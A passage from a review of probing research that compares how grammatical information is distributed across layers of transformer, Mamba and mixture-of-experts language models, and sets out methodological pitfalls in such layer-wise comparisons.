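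BERT kept its part-of-speech information up to layer 9 on most tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall as early as layer 5, and the largest drops exceeded 35 and 70 percent, respectively. Accuracy fell more after training on sentiment (SST), inference (MNLI) and question answering (QNLI) than on the other three tasks. Durrani and colleagues suggest that linguistic knowledge matters more for some tasks than for others. The difference may instead come from the amount of training, since SST, MNLI and QNLI each have more than 60,000 training examples and the other three tasks each have fewer than 10,000.

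In a second experiment, Durrani and colleagues removed the first six or the last six layers from the model itself. Following earlier work, they fine-tuned the shortened models, which gave the remaining layers a chance to adapt. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost:

| Model | SST, last six | SST, first six | MNLI, last six | MNLI, first six | QNLI, last six | QNLI, first six |
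|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.2 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| XLNet | 1.7 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 17.9 | 2.4 | 7.4 |

Removing the first six layers hurt every model more than removing the last six, on every task. According to Durrani and colleagues, RoBERTa's losses were larger because its linguistic knowledge was mostly in the lower layers after fine-tuning, whereas BERT still had some in the higher layers.

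Their other results don't fit this explanation well. They ranked neurons by their usefulness to a part-of-speech probe and trained a new probe on the bottom 5 percent. In XLNet, the new probe's accuracy fell from 91.2 percent before fine-tuning to 10.3 percent after fine-tuning on QNLI, the largest drop in any model or task. By this measure, part-of-speech information had become most concentrated in that model, and the most useful neurons for another grammatical task had moved to the lower layers. Yet removing XLNet's first six layers lowered its QNLI score by 7.4 points, the same as in BERT. In RoBERTa, the probe on the bottom neurons lost the most accuracy after fine-tuning on SST, the task on which removing the first layers reduced performance least.

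Another problem is that Durrani and colleagues removed the layers before fine-tuning, so the shortened models never went through the changes that the probes had found in the full ones. In all the shortened models, layer 7 received the embeddings directly instead of the output of layer 6. RoBERTa may have recovered less well from this, regardless of where its grammatical information was.

Of the six routing models, only Phi-3.5-MoE was instruction-tuned. This is probably a smaller problem than fine-tuning a model as a sentiment classifier, because instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next word, while a sentiment classifier no longer has to. Li and Subramani saw the same general pattern in six models with and without instruction tuning, though none was a mixture-of-experts model.

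### Vectors that share a layer number

Software can also make two models look more different than they are. Jiang found two cases of this when comparing transformers with Mamba, which has no attention.

Each Mamba layer separately returns its contribution and the residual stream from before that contribution was added. The hidden state after the layer is the sum of these two vectors. A researcher who stores only the residual stream unknowingly gets the previous layer's hidden state. The relative distance between that vector and the correct one was 0.31 in the middle of the model and over 0.90 at either end.

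A widely used software library also lists hidden states differently for Pythia and Mamba. For Pythia, it stores a vector before each layer and a final one after the last normalisation, which rescales the vector before the model predicts a word. For Mamba, it stores a vector after each layer. Entries with the same number are therefore one layer apart, and Pythia's last entry, unlike its others, is rescaled.

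These errors affect the first and last layers most, and those are the layers that an input ablation compares. If a researcher removes the first entry from each list, Pythia's probe loses only the embedding, while Mamba's loses the output of layer 1. An error of this kind had already led to the wrong conclusion that deleting the probe's direction did little harm at any layer of Mamba-130M. The probe and the deletion had used different vectors, and once they used the same one, Mamba had the largest loss of the three pretrained models. Comparisons involving hybrids such as Falcon-H1, which have attention and state-space components in the same layer, need at least as much care.

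Even correctly matched hidden states can differ greatly in scale. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only around 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layer of GPT-2 Small, a single direction accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation, while the same share took 451 directions in BERT Base. A probe that penalises large weights or mixes several layers will treat such models differently unless the researcher rescales the values first.

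### Profiles that reverse with the property

The property can matter more than the architecture. Jiang trained four-layer models on Parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd) and on bracket depth, and probed every layer for the answer. In this table, 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect:

| Task | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
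| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At every layer before the last, results differ more between the two tasks than between the two architectures. The bracket results alone suggest that transformers make information available early, while the Parity results suggest the opposite.

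Jiang then kept the bracket sequences the same and changed only what the models learned to predict. One group predicted the type of the innermost open bracket and another predicted the depth. At layer 3 of the transformers, a probe recovered the bracket type with an accuracy of 0.96 in the first group and 0.54 in the second (chance was 0.50). This difference may be limited to small models, because it disappeared in models with 1.4 billion parameters when Jiang compared them at equal accuracy on their own tasks.

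A similar contrast appears in natural language. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) studied a Greek model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Greek allows the subject of a relative clause to come before or after its verb without changing the meaning. Probes distinguished the two orders best in the middle layers, and their accuracy fell towards chance in the last ones. The same happened in an instruction-tuned version and in one trained further on financial text. Part-of-speech tags, by contrast, remain readable almost to the end of LLaMA-3-8B, a very similar model.

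The fall in the Greek study may be partly because the probe received only four summary numbers for each sentence and layer. A probe with the full hidden states might have lost less. But the study also found that a probe trained on late layers tended to rank sentences the wrong way round when tested on early ones. If two layers encode the same contrast with opposite signs, blending them into one vector can cancel it, while placing them side by side preserves both. How researchers combine layers can therefore affect results for one property or model more than another.

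### Patterns that recur anyway

Given these differences, any pattern that recurs across models deserves some weight. Li and Subramani used the same probes and the same text on 19 models of English with 12 to 48 layers and up to 8 billion parameters. Inflection was easy to recover throughout, while the base form became harder to recover with depth in every group of models. The rate of this decline varied, and the base form stayed readable to a greater depth in models with more than 5 billion parameters than in smaller ones.

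Li and Subramani acknowledge that the contrast between base forms and inflections may arise partly because base forms are harder to identify, since there are thousands of them and only a few inflections. The amount of training may also affect the rate of decline. In two models they tested at several stages of training, base-form accuracy tended to fall as training went on, while inflection was easy to recover almost from the start.

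*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested POS tags in LLaMA-3-8B using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally, each number, or feature, corresponds to something recognisable. Probes on these features did about equally well at all layers, with a slight dip in the last few. About 500 features were enough to tag 87 percent of words correctly at layers 2 and 30, and 88 percent at layer 15.

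The features behind those scores changed, however. Bondielli and colleagues needed 71 features to cover 95 percent of prepositions and similar words at layer 2, but 16 at layer 30. For proper nouns, the number rose from 22 to 60. The model may therefore encode the tags differently at two depths even when accuracy is equal.

A flat curve doesn't show that grammatical analysis is present at every depth. A probe on the embedding alone scored 0.88, as high as the probe on all the features at layer 30, while the original hidden state at that layer scored 0.92. The embedding result suggests that word identity could account for nearly all of the features' accuracy. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role, because a probe reached only 0.54 when they gave each word a random tag. But random tags are harder to learn because similar words no longer share a tag.

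### Comparisons that survive

The safest comparison is between the two ends of a single model, using the same property, signal and probe. Both ends then share the same objective, further training and total depth, and the prefix and suffix have equal numbers of layers. The only remaining problems are those that affect the two ends differently, such as a normalised last vector or expert numbers that are harder to use in late layers.

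If researchers use one procedure on several models, they can also compare whether the early or late layers matter more in each. Antoine and colleagues, for example, found that the first layers mattered more in three of six models. The sizes of the gaps between early and late layers would be much harder to compare, even if the figures were available, because the models differ in depth, number of experts and overall accuracy. Even models that share a design can give different results. The first three layers' share of the gains varied widely across the seven BERT models in Kunz and Kuhlmann's study.

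Researchers can attribute a difference to the architecture only if the models differ in little else. Voita and colleagues compared models that differed mainly in their training objectives. To study routing in the same way, researchers could train small models on the same text with 8, 16 and 64 experts per layer, keeping the depth and the number of parameters used per token fixed.

Results from hidden states can rule out information in a routing path, but they can't show that it is there. A router computes its choice of expert from the residual stream, so if even a very flexible probe could not recover a tag from the router's input, that layer's choice of expert could not reveal it either. But a probe may recover a tag that has no effect on the router's choice. The flat curves in dense models therefore neither support nor contradict the early advantage in dbrx-base, deepseek-moe and Phi-3.5-MoE.
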